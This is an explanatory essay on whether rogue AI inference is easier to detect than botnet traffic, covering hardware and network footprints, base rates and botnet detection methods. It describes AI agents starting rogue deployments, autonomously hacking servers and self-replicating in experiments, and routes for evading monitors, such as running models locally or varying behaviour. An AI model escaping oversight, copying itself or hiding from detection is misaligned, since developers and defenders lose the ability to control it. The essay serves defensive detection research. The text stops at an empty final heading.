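# Is rogue AI inference easier to detect than botnet traffic?

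## Botnets, rogue inference and what it means to detect them

A botnet is a set of compromised machines that carry out an operator's commands. Criminals have run botnets for more than two decades, and defenders have been learning to find them for about as long. Rogue inference is newer. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, and it is rogue when the owner of the model, the hardware or the account has not authorised it. A person can start it, and in principle so can the AI system itself.

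A bot needs little more than a network connection, while running a capable language model takes specialised processors, a great deal of memory, electricity and a complete copy of the model. These requirements seem to make rogue inference easier to find and stop than a bot, but that conclusion depends on several steps that are easy to overlook.

### What runs on the machine

A bot is a small program that malware installs on somebody's computer, router or camera. It runs in the background and occasionally contacts its operator over a channel called command and control (C2) to fetch instructions and report back. Most of its tasks take little computing power, such as sending spam, trying a list of stolen passwords, or joining thousands of other machines in flooding a website with requests. Botnets that mine cryptocurrency are an exception, because mining loads the processor. The owner of an infected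 machine may notice nothing, because each bot does so little and the operator relies on having many of them.

A language model is stored as a large file of learned numbers called weights. To run the model, a machine must load the weights into memory, normally that of a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. During the prefill phase, the processor works through the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results. During the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back through the model to get the next, until a special token marks the end. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes this loop.

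Much of the burden on memory comes from decode. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), the hardware must fetch all of the weights and the stored intermediate results to produce each token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes power draw as high but brief during prefill, and lower but much longer during decode. Bots have no comparable pattern of memory use or power draw.

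However, the machine that sends the prompt may not be the one that runs the model. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might spot AI systems beyond human control, points out that an AI agent (software that lets a model choose actions and then carries them out) can run on a consumer laptop with an internet connection if it calls a model hosted elsewhere. The heavy footprint is then in the host's data centre, among those of the host's other customers.

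### Size, distinctiveness and vantage point

A footprint is the set of physical, network and financial traces that an activity leaves. How detectable it is depends on its size, its distinctiveness and the observer's vantage point, although people who call a footprint "detectable" often have its size in mind. Distinctiveness is how much a trace differs from the traces of legitimate activity, whatever its size. A vantage point is the position from which a particular party can observe the trace.

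To detect something, an observer needs a sign that distinguishes it from ordinary activity and must be in a position to notice that sign. A forty-tonne lorry carrying stolen televisions is easy to see, but its size doesn't help the police because it looks like every other lorry. Gas companies add a strong-smelling chemical to household gas, so anyone in the kitchen can recognise even a tiny leak, because almost nothing else there smells like it. If the house is empty, though, nobody is there to notice the smell.

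The same separation shows up on office computers. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find AI agents that employees run without their company's approval. (These are people using tools, not AI systems acting on their own.) An agent typically holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the machine, and so do many ordinary developer tools. Canale and Soulis define an agent's "behavioural twin" as the same program, with the same pattern of commands and connections, talking to a service unrelated to AI. The symbol β denotes everything observable about a program's behaviour except names and addresses. If an agent *a* and its twin *b* have β(*a*) = β(*b*), then any detector *f* that uses only β must return *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so it flags both or neither.

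Canale and Soulis call the result trivial, and it is, but it has practical consequences. On a test bench of 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. Their own detector also checks one small trace, whether the remote address belongs to a known AI service. It flagged no twins and caught every agent in most of the runs. The bench ran on a single workstation, so the result illustrates the principle better than it predicts error rates elsewhere. Canale and Soulis also concede that a richer behavioural detector, which they did not build, might use the timing and volume of traffic to tell some real agents from real automation.

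They also analyze where to look. Equipment on the company network can detect a connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, so it can't distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script. A model that runs entirely on a laptop sends no outside traffic. Software installed on the laptop can detect both the local model and the program that opened a connection.

### Base rates and false alarms

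Even a distinctive trace may not be distinctive enough, for a reason more arithmetical than technological. A detector can miss a genuine case (a false negative) or raise an alarm over a harmless one (a false positive). According to a University of Texas lecture on intrusion detection, avoiding just one of these errors is easy. A detector can avoid all false negatives by always sounding the alarm, or all false positives by never sounding it.

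Three quantities describe how well a detector does in practice:

- The base rate is the share of observed cases that are really rogue.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real case.

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision, meaning that few of its alarms are real, if rogue jobs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company monitors a million GPU jobs, ten of them rogue. Its detector catches all ten and has a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. The harmless jobs produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only ten of roughly 1,010 alarms are real, and precision is about 1%. If the same detector monitored only 1,000 jobs, ten of them rogue, it would raise about one false alarm, and precision would be around 91% because the base rate of rogue jobs is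 higher.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about computer break-ins, arguing that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to catch attacks does. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that hackers are so rare that even when a good system flags a user, that user may still be more likely innocent than not. Staff who see mostly false alarms tend to ignore the system or switch it off, as the Texas lecture also warns.

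Botnet detection has the same base-rate problem, so the base rate alone does not make either botnets or rogue inference easier to detect. It does make the choice of where to look matter a great deal. Almost any sustained inference in an accounting firm's server room is worth investigating, because nobody there has a legitimate reason to run a large language model, whereas the same activity is normal at a company that sells inference.

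### Five settings for rogue inference

The size of the visible footprint, what surrounds it and who could observe it all depend on where the model runs. In the table below, an endpoint is a network address where a model accepts requests and returns output.

| Setting | Where the model runs | What makes it rogue | Who is closest to the traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented cloud compute | On a provider's GPUs, under an account opened for the purpose | The weights are stolen, or the customer obtained the account by deception | The cloud provider and whoever handles the payment |
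| A hijacked machine or cloud account | On a victim's hardware, or on cloud hardware that the victim pays for | The victim never agreed | The victim, and the cloud provider if there is one |
| Somebody else's model endpoint | On the servers of a model company, or of anyone who hosts a model | The account holder or host never agreed | The host and whoever receives the bill |
| Privately owned hardware | In a home, office or private data centre, with the hardware owner's consent | The owner of the weights never agreed | The hardware owner; from outside, the electricity and internet suppliers |
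| The developer's own cluster | Inside the company that made the model | The company does not know of it or has not permitted it | The developer |

Rogue inference on someone else's model endpoint is the exception. The intruder copies no weights and needs no GPU, only stolen credentials or a server that its owner left exposed. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The intruder's own footprint can be as small as a bot's, so the difference in footprint that motivates this comparison remains only on the host's side, where the extra requests are mixed in with paid ones.

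The contrast can also blur because rogue inference and a botnet can be parts of the same system. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, released in a sealed test network. The worm ran a freely downloadable model on the compromised machines that had GPUs, and machines too weak to run a model sent their queries to the ones that could. On the network, the weak machines behaved much like bots, and only a few machines carried the heavy computing load. The worm used no outside model provider, so no provider could have cut it off.

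On privately owned hardware, detection is difficult mostly because of who can observe the activity. Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders have fewer ways to detect agents as the agents move from the cloud to fully local machines. The hardware owner could observe everything, but in this setting the owner is willingly involved.

*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a rogue deployment as one that lacks the developer's safety measures, whether the AI, an employee or an outside hacker set it up. The essay separates internal deployments, which run inside the developer's data centre, from external ones, which run on hardware the developer does not control. Internal deployments may be harder to prevent, because the weights are already there and a few lines of code might be enough to start one. An external deployment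 requires stealing the weights, and a cap on outgoing data could make the theft of such a huge file easy to notice. Internal deployments are easier to end because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut it down, though this means shutting down all of it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This judgement concerns what could have happened during one month, rather than how many rogue deployments occurred. METR expected the plausible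 robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months.

The broader term "rogue inference" covers both a criminal running a chatbot on a stolen cloud account and an AI system copying itself to one. The two may leave similar traces on the hardware, but they may differ a lot in how fast they react, how they try to avoid notice and how much compute they seek. A case of one is therefore only partial evidence about the other.

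### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that rogue inference is easier to detect than botnet traffic comes to this:

1. Inference needs heavy resources.
2. The use of those resources leaves traces.
3. An observer can tell the traces from those of legitimate work.
4. A party able to act sees the traces.
5. That party acts in time.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the size of the footprint, premise 3 is about distinctiveness, and premise 4 is about vantage point. All five premises have to hold in the same setting. It would not help if cloud providers had an excellent view but the rogue model ran in somebody's garage. Because the conclusion is a comparison, even five true premises would show only that rogue inference is detectable, not that it is easier to detect than botnet traffic. Premise 1 hardly applies to bots, but they have to communicate, and defenders have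 long-established methods of detecting that communication.

Bollinger and colleagues come close to making this argument. They hold that an AI agent cannot fully escape its physical resource constraints, and that an escaped agent would have to acquire outside resources, which in principle leaves traces in cloud traffic, payments and unusual patterns of requests. They single out an "inference chokepoint". A chokepoint is a party or facility that an activity must pass through and that can observe and stop it. They argue that frontier-level reasoning runs through a small number of cloud providers, and that traffic to those providers is the most reliable structural place to look for such an agent.

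Their own evidence counts against premise 3. After interviewing 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence, they report that identifying such traces is considerably harder in practice than in theory, because a rogue agent's compute use is difficult to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. On premise 4, they note that the cloud and model companies that can see the traces are not the people currently watching for AI risks. They acknowledge that any of their assumptions could be wrong, including that a misaligned agent needs observable infrastructure and behaves distinguishably from human-controlled AI. There is no confirmed incident to check any of this against. The chokepoint claim also seems to hold only for models that few can host, but Guan and colleagues' worm needed a model small enough to run on a single GPU.

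The same problem arises one step later, in an experiment by the research group Palisade. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up working copies of a model there. This produced signals a defender could look for: very large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference servers and network scanning. But Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and inference servers are routine wherever people do machine learning. Only servers with suitable GPUs could host a copy, which favours the defender because such servers are still a small fraction of those reachable from the internet.

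As for premise 5, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. I would not rely heavily on that comparison.

The ten days cover intrusions of every sort, including many that never use a GPU, and the test servers had no defences and one easy flaw each. Guan and colleagues' worm was much slower because it had to work out a new attack for each machine, which took hundreds of calls to the model. It needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network that had no antivirus or active firewall. Conventional worms replay a fixed attack at network speed, and in 2017 WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The heavy computation that inference requires helps defenders in this one respect, by giving them more time, though Guan and colleagues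 expect that time to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

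## How botnet traffic is found

A bot uses few of its host machine's resources, but it has to get instructions from elsewhere. Most detection methods look for that communication, or for many bots acting on the same instructions.

### Flow records and regular check-ins

A router can log traffic without storing its content. Each log entry, called a flow record, gives the two addresses, the time and duration, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. A bot that checks its C2 server for commands every few minutes produces a long series of small, similar flows to one destination, a pattern analysts call beaconing. A person who keeps returning to a news site also produces repeated flows, but their timing and size vary. Harmless software that checks for updates looks more like a bot, which causes some false alarms.

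The operator of the network between a bot and its server, usually an employer, a university or an internet provider, can keep flow records, but many operators don't check the traffic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates a 90% chance (range 80% to 100%) that an attacker's C2 channel works against a small or medium-sized firm. Such firms let most outgoing web traffic through and rarely have the equipment to examine it. The figure is an estimate for a typical firm, not a measured rate.

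Older detectors compare the content of traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Signatures raise few false alarms on known bots but miss new or altered ones, according to *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* (2026). They also work less well now that most C2 traffic is encrypted with TLS, which ordinary websites use too. An observer on the network can't read the commands but can still see the timing and size of messages and part of the handshake, the opening exchange in which two machines agree on how to encrypt.

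Those remaining traces can be enough to recognise a botnet that somebody has already studied. *CoCoSpot*, which uses features such as the sequence of message lengths, recognised more than 88% of C2 flows with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Its test data held over 87,000 C2 flows from more than 20 botnets. Where C2 traffic is rare, however, most alarms would be false even at that false-positive rate.

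### Laboratory scores and live networks

Many published detectors score far better than CoCoSpot, but some of those scores come from mistakes in the test. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) tried to measure how much such mistakes can inflate scores. They collected 17,577 encrypted flows from recordings of 62 real infections involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that intruders also use. Their detectors used flow statistics, the regularity of check-ins and details of the handshake. They put each recording entirely into either the training data or the test data, so that a detector couldn't score well by memorising one intruder's server.

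The best combination of detectors had a precision of 0.856 and a recall (the share of real cases caught) of 0.918. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one harmless flow in five, though this is approximate because both are averages over five rounds of testing. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.878, compared with the 0.711 that a detector would score by flagging everything. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues deliberately let statistics from the test recordings leak into the training data, the F1 of a handshake-based detector rose by 0.28, about ten times the largest real improvement they measured.

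They also found that the base rate depends on whether one counts single flows or groups of flows. C2 traffic made up 55.1% of the flows, but one infected machine can contact the same server hundreds of times. When they grouped flows by recording, source, destination and port, only 4.2% of the 2,132 groups were malicious. Grouping is closer to how a security team works, since it blocks destinations rather than single flows. Even 4.2% is high, because every recording came from a reported infection.

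Botnet traffic is harder to detect when an intruder disguises it. In a simulation where command-and-control (C2) traffic imitated the handshake and flow features of harmless traffic, every detection model did worse than flagging everything. The simulation assumed perfect imitation, so it shows an upper limit on what evasion can achieve. An intruder can change the handshake in a few minutes, but changing the traffic pattern means giving up speed, bandwidth and stability.

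*IDSMorph* (2026), at the other extreme, reports on a month of traffic from a live network with about 350 active client machines. Less than 0.0005% of the 2.268 billion traffic records, or at most about 11,000, were malicious or anomalous. The detector had an average precision of 0.9999 and a recall of 1.0, and it caught C2 beacons that checked in infrequently. If the precision figure covers the whole month, it implies about one false alarm in two billion records.

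That would largely solve the base-rate problem, but the recall figure is hard to accept as it stands, because showing that a detector missed nothing on a live network requires a complete list of the malicious traffic. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues couldn't get such a list even for known infections, because in 20 of their 62 recordings no encrypted flow went to any published C2 address. *IDSMorph* is good evidence that a detector can keep false alarms very low on one network, but weaker evidence that it finds every bot.

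A detector can also do well on one set of traffic and badly on another. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a system that replayed a laboratory recording of a botnet and found all 646 malicious events, with two false alarms among about 12,000 harmless ones (0.017%). On a different traffic sample, the system's fast detector wrongly flagged 6.61%, but a second detector cut the false alarms about 500-fold. Classifiers trained on GPU telemetry also need to be tested on unfamiliar workloads.

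### Domain names

Defenders can easily cut off a bot that has one fixed server address in its code by blocking that address. Many operators therefore give their bots domain names, which they can point at a new server whenever they lose the old one. Some use a domain generation algorithm (DGA), a formula that produces a fresh list of names from an input such as the date. The bot and its operator both compute the list. The operator registers one or two of the names, and the bot tries the names on the list in turn until it reaches a server.

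The search leaves a trace in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. A bot may look up hundreds of names that don't exist, many of them random-looking strings of letters. The operator of the DNS server that handles these lookups is best placed to notice them. That operator may be the victim's employer, an internet provider or a public DNS service. If the lookups are encrypted and go to an outside service, the local network's operator can't see the names, but the outside service's operator still can.

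In *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection Via Algorithm Generated Domain (DGA) Classification*, Félix (2025) trained a neural network to tell algorithm-generated domain names from ordinary ones, with 97.2% accuracy. Half of the 100,000 names in the data set were malicious, a far higher share than in real traffic. If the 2.8% error rate applied equally to both kinds of name, a million harmless lookups would produce 28,000 false alarms. Real systems can reduce this number by waiting for many suspicious lookups from the same machine before raising an alarm.

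Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar styles of domain name. *Gravity Falls* (2026) assembled malicious domains from text-message phishing and found both traditional and machine-learning methods poorly suited to identifying most of them. Phishing domains have to look plausible to the people who click on them, whereas a domain contacted only by bots can be any string. The result is therefore better evidence of how poorly detectors transfer than of how often they miss bots.

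### Machines that behave alike

Two older systems, both tested on the campus network of Georgia Tech's College of Computing, show how combining weak signs can overcome a low base rate. Gu, Porras and colleagues (2007), in *BotHunter*, followed the history of a single machine. The system sat at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet and watched for five kinds of event:

- somebody outside scans the machine for weaknesses
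- somebody outside attacks it
- the machine downloads a program
- it contacts a possible C2 server
- it starts scanning other machines

Each of these happens often on a healthy network, so BotHunter raised an alarm only if it detected an attack followed by at least one of the three outgoing signs, or at least two different outgoing signs. It didn't require a strict order, since a network monitor often misses a step.

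Gu and colleagues tested BotHunter on machines they had left open to infection. In three weeks, it detected 1,920 of 2,019 infections (95.1%), and corrupted data explained most of the misses. The team had earlier run it for four months on live campus traffic, where it reduced more than 2.5 million sensor warnings to 98 alarms, fewer than one a day. They conservatively counted all 98 as false. The detection rate and the false-alarm count come from different networks, but BotHunter also detected all ten infections that the team inserted into recorded campus traffic.

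*BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) looked for bots by comparing machines with each other. Bots in the same botnet run the same program and take commands from the same operator, so they should communicate and act in similar ways. BotMiner grouped machines by the timing and size of their traffic, then separately by suspicious activity such as scanning, sending spam or downloading programs. It gave a machine a high score as a likely bot when its traffic group and its activity group overlapped.

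BotMiner measured the overlap between an activity group *A* and a communication group *C* as |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|, the number of machines in both groups divided by the number in either. Suppose ten machines send spam, ten share a traffic pattern, and eight do both. The overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67. If only one of the spamming machines had the shared traffic pattern, the overlap would be 1/19, or about 0.05. Overlaps between two different types of suspicious activity also raised the score.

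Gu and colleagues tested BotMiner by adding recorded traffic from eight botnets to a day of live campus traffic. It found every bot in six of the botnets, 258 of 259 in another, and three of four in the last. Over ten days of campus traffic without added bots, it wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day, at most 1% of the machines. The bots had run outside the campus network, several of them in a closed virtual network.

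BotMiner requires traffic from at least two bots in the same botnet. A university, large company or internet provider can supply this, but a household with one infected camera cannot. Encryption weakens BotMiner relatively little because its communication groups use only flow records, although encryption can hide the program downloads that serve as one sign of suspicious activity. It weakens BotHunter more because several of BotHunter's sensors compare content with signatures.

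### Shared addresses and residential proxies

All these methods become harder when an address no longer identifies one machine. A proxy relays traffic so that it appears to come from the proxy. A residential proxy does this from a device in somebody's home, using an address that belongs to a consumer internet provider, as *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) explains. A website that blocks traffic from data centres will therefore let this traffic in, and defenders who trace an attack will reach an uninvolved household.

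They can't simply block the address either. Some internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, and blocking it would cut off all of them. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large content delivery network, which delivers web pages from servers around the world, and found that less than 2% of active addresses carried over 40% of the traffic.

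A monitor inside the infected network is in a better position because it can tell the network's machines apart and can still see a bot's check-ins when they go through a proxy. However, the proxy hides their true destination, so the monitor can't check it against a list of known C2 servers.

### Honeypots, sinkholes and crawlers

A honeypot is a decoy machine with no legitimate users. People connect to it only by mistake, out of curiosity or to attack it, so the base rate of attacks is high. The 2,019 infections in the BotHunter test came from honeypots that used 26 virtual machines to answer traffic sent to a block of about 32,000 unused addresses. Encryption is less of an obstacle with a honeypot because the defender controls the machine on which the bot runs. A residential proxy can still hide where an attack came from.

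However, honeypots give a skewed picture of botnet infections. Every infection in the BotHunter test arrived through one of two network ports, both associated with weaknesses in old versions of Windows. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that honeypot counts depend on how the honeypots are set up, so they mean little unless researchers state which devices they imitated, where and for how long.

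A sinkhole is a server that defenders run in place of the botnet operator's. Authorities can take over a command-and-control domain and point it at the sinkhole, or researchers who have worked out a botnet's domain generation algorithm can register one of its future names before the operator does. The bots then connect to the defenders' server. False alarms are rare because little else has a reason to contact that server using the bots' protocol. The defenders learn the address of each infected connection but usually need the internet provider to identify the customer behind it.

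Seizing a server or domain is not enough against a peer-to-peer botnet, because its bots pass commands among themselves. Researchers can instead crawl the botnet with a program that speaks the bots' protocol, asks one bot for its list of other bots, contacts those, and repeats. This maps the bots that accept connections from the internet but misses many behind home routers. Researchers can also join the botnet by running copies of its bot. The traffic of two peer-to-peer botnets in the BotMiner study came from a setup that can run hundreds of copies of a bot in an imitation of Windows, with spam and other harmful functions disabled. Encryption protects these botnets only until researchers extract the protocol and any keys from a captured bot.

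### Sality's unnoticed machines

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since 2003, shows how long a large botnet can survive after investigators know about it. At its peak it had over a million infected machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (2026). Europol began supporting work against it in 2017. On 31 August 2026, authorities from the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted it with help from Europol, the security firm CrowdStrike and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation.

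The exact number of owners who never noticed is unknown. In the operation, Shadowserver identified infections and had victims notified through internet providers and national response teams, which suggests that most owners didn't already know. Europol has linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality, but this isn't a count of machines, because a machine's address can change many times over two decades and many machines can share one address. CrowdStrike puts the number of infected machines that received malicious payloads through the botnet at more than 15,000.

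Investigators found machines infected with Sality through the bots' routine checks on one another. Each bot kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach from the internet, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Peers that answered gained reputation, and the bot eventually dropped those that didn't. The bots didn't verify who their peers were, so investigators could use the checks to replace real peers on the lists with sinkholes. The infected machines then began reporting to CrowdStrike.

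None of this required the machines' owners to notice anything odd. Sality's small footprint hid it from them, but outsiders who understood its protocol could still detect it.

### Did botnets have chokepoints?

Most botnets depend on a server that companies can shut down or block, contrary to the common view that inference depends on a few companies while botnets are too spread out to disrupt. If a conventional botnet's command-and-control (C2) server goes down, the bots become a collection of isolated infected machines, according to the BotMiner paper. The server is usually in a hosting company's data centre, and the company can switch it off or hand it to the police. The registrar that sold the domain name can suspend or redirect it. Internet providers can block traffic to the server and tell customers that their machines are infected.

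The police use this leverage regularly. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) describes a November 2026 action by Europol and forces in nine countries against three malware operations. They took 235 servers and 257 domains. Gootloader, which infects machines so that other malware can follow, lost 218 domains but only 14 servers. StealC, which steals passwords, lost 102 servers. Action against StealC had already begun in June, so a takedown need not end an operation.

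Residential proxy networks can have chokepoints too. The FBI and Google took down the NetNut network in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).

Peer-to-peer designs remove much of this leverage. According to a Europol statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (2026), disrupting individual parts of Sality did not necessarily bring down the rest. The malware also spread by attaching itself to program files, so new infections appeared without the operator's effort. Even so, Sality used domain names that authorities could seize, and its peer lists were also a weak point. The peer-list weakness was in Sality's protocol, and other peer-to-peer botnets may not have it.

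A chokepoint is also less useful if the operator can rebuild quickly. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (2026), published by the security company Trend Micro, draws on more than 200 session logs of a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini to run a small botnet. He directed the AI, so this was not a case of an AI system acting on its own. After firewalls and antivirus software began to block his C2 connection, he told Gemini to study a migration guide it had helped write, and the new server was running six minutes later.

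The six minutes cover only part of the job. The bots did not connect to the new server, and the AI confirmed that they were all back only two hours and 40 minutes after the start, including a break the operator took. The botnet had only eight computers, all in a dental clinic. The operator was also moving voluntarily, while the old server was still running and the network company Cloudflare was dividing the bots' traffic between the two. If the server and the domain had been seized, he would probably have had to find another way to reach his bots.

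TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but have less effect when criminals can rebuild so easily. It recommends that defenders also block the connection on the network and watch for bots trying to reconnect. The operator had meanwhile come to depend on Gemini, which did almost all of the technical work but refused to build him a self-spreading program.

### Why uniform bots help defenders

Sality's bots all checked their peers in the same way, so one technique worked against all of them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a May report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, extend this point to conventional botnets and worms in general. Every infected machine behaves the same way, so a single patch or shared signature can stop all of them at once. AI agents that adapt at each step would remove this advantage, because a defender who had worked out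 how one agent behaved might learn little about the next.

The older BotMiner system relies on bots resembling each other. Its definition of a botnet excludes those whose operator commands each bot individually, and the paper describes such botnets as unlikely in practice because they take the operator more effort. An AI agent could do that work, which removes much of the reason to expect bots to stay alike.

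There are already signs of this in malware. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, a program Google documented in 2025, which prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code. Malware that alters its own code is much older than language models, but building it used to take specialists. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect self-alteration to become a default feature of malware.

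New code defeats signatures of the old code, but defenders may still recognise the program if it behaves the same way. In the dental clinic botnet, according to TrendAI, the AI could replace file names and other indicators on request, but the bots kept contacting their server every five seconds. An agent that also varied its timing, targets and methods would be much harder to link to related agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues predict a significant gap between how well conventional and AI-driven attacks are detected, but they acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how such agents behave and that early research has found some recognisable signatures.

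Adaptation also requires inference, which ordinary bots don't need. PROMPTFLUX has to contact Gemini, which gives Google a view of it that no company had of older bots. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that avoided this by running its own model. Its weaker machines sent queries to the ones with GPUs. These queries are a kind of C2 traffic, but they can stay inside the victim's network. BotHunter monitored only the boundary with the internet, and BotMiner discarded flows between internal machines, so neither system as tested would have examined them.

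## How much memory, electricity and data transfer inference needs

Comparing the footprint of inference with that of a bot is largely arithmetic, starting with the size of the weights. The file size is the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bits each one takes up. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, reduces the file to half or a quarter of the size, usually with little loss of quality.

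### Memory

A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 35 GB. It fits on one data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 GB of memory. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. Its weights would fill 89% of the GPU memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total.

The rest of the memory holds the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token of a conversation. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of the energy efficiency of inference, puts these at about 55 KB per token on each of eight GPUs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, or 440 KB in total. At that rate, the 45 GB left on the H100 would hold about 100,000 tokens, enough for one very long agent session or about a dozen conversations of 8,000 tokens.

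Memory also limits speed, because the GPU has to read the weights again for each new token. An H100 can read 3.35 TB a second, enough to read the 70-billion-parameter model's 35 GB of weights about 96 times. A single conversation therefore can't go much faster than 96 tokens a second, unless the software uses shortcuts such as guessing several tokens ahead. A computer with enough memory but a slower connection to it can run the same model more slowly.

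### Electricity

A GPU running a model draws hundreds of watts. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports a median of 312.5 watts on an H100 and 216.4 watts on an H200, for small models giving short answers. These readings come from the GPU's own sensor and leave out the rest of the server.

According to *The 1/W Law*, an H100 GPU uses about 43% of its rated power when idle and 86% under a full inference load, or roughly 300 and 600 watts for a version rated at 700 watts. By these figures, rogue inference on a GPU that was already switched on would add at most about 300 watts to the owner's power use.

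Neither study reports a measurement for a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs, but multiplying the single-GPU figures by eight gives about 1.7 to 4.8 kilowatts, excluding processors, fans and cooling. That is about as much as one to three electric heaters running day and night. A household would probably notice this on its electricity bill, but in a 10-megawatt data centre even 4.8 kilowatts is about 0.05% of the load. This estimate doesn't show whether the pattern of power draw would reveal more than the amount.

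A bot uses very little power compared with AI inference. Tushir, Sehgal and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of DoS Attacks on Resource-constrained IoT Devices*, infected small devices with Mirai, malware that builds botnets out of cameras, routers and similar equipment. A device used 38.44% more energy than normal while it was flooding a target with traffic. If it normally drew 5 watts, the attack would add about 2. *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (2020) summarises earlier research which found that Mirai has a negligible effect on power when it is not attacking.

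### Moving the weights

The weights have to reach the machine before the model can run there. The table gives transfer times over a connection running at a constant 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. Malware varies in size, and 1 MB is an assumed round figure that is generous for a simple bot.

| File | Size | Transfer time at 1 Gbit/s | Size relative to the bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot program | 1 MB | 0.008 seconds | 1 |
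| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 4,000 |
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | 35 GB | 280 seconds | 35,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 1,000,000 |

At 100 megabits a second, the 35 GB file would take about 47 minutes and the 1 TB file about 22 hours.

Encryption does little to hide a transfer of this size, since a flow record includes the number of bytes sent. An intruder can slow the transfer down so that it stands out less, but that gives the defender more time to notice. The transfer is the strongest network trace that rogue inference leaves, and it is much larger than anything a bot produces during installation. But it happens only once on each machine, and not at all if the weights are already there.

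### Little traffic once the model runs

A running model produces very little data. At 50 tokens a second and about 4 bytes of text per token, it writes 200 bytes a second, or about 17 MB a day if it runs continuously. At that rate, its output would take more than five years to match the size of the 35 GB file and about 160 years to match the 1 TB file.

Network traffic can be larger than the text it carries. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, and each message also carries addresses and labels. If every token travelled in its own 200-byte message, the daily total would be about 860 MB rather than 17 MB. A server answering 100 people at once would multiply either figure by 100. An agent that calls a remote model may also resend the whole conversation with each request.

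If the agent runs on the same machine, none of this text has to leave it, so a network monitor can't record it. An agent that makes its own decisions may also not need instructions from an operator, in which case a search for C2 traffic would find nothing.

A bot, by contrast, needs the network to work. A waiting bot sends very little, perhaps 0.3 MB a day if it exchanges 1 KB with its server every five minutes. But a bot that floods a website at 10 megabits a second sends 17 MB in 14 seconds. More people can observe a botnet attack than inference, because most of the activity in an attack happens on the network rather than inside the machine.

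An agent that acts in the outside world transfers more than the model's text, because it has to open web pages, download software, log in to other computers or send messages. A single 3 MB web page is as much data as about four hours of the model's text. This activity may well expose the agent, for instance if it scans other machines for weaknesses, but the methods that would catch it also catch bots and human intruders, so they would not show that a model was behind it.

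### What encrypted token streams reveal

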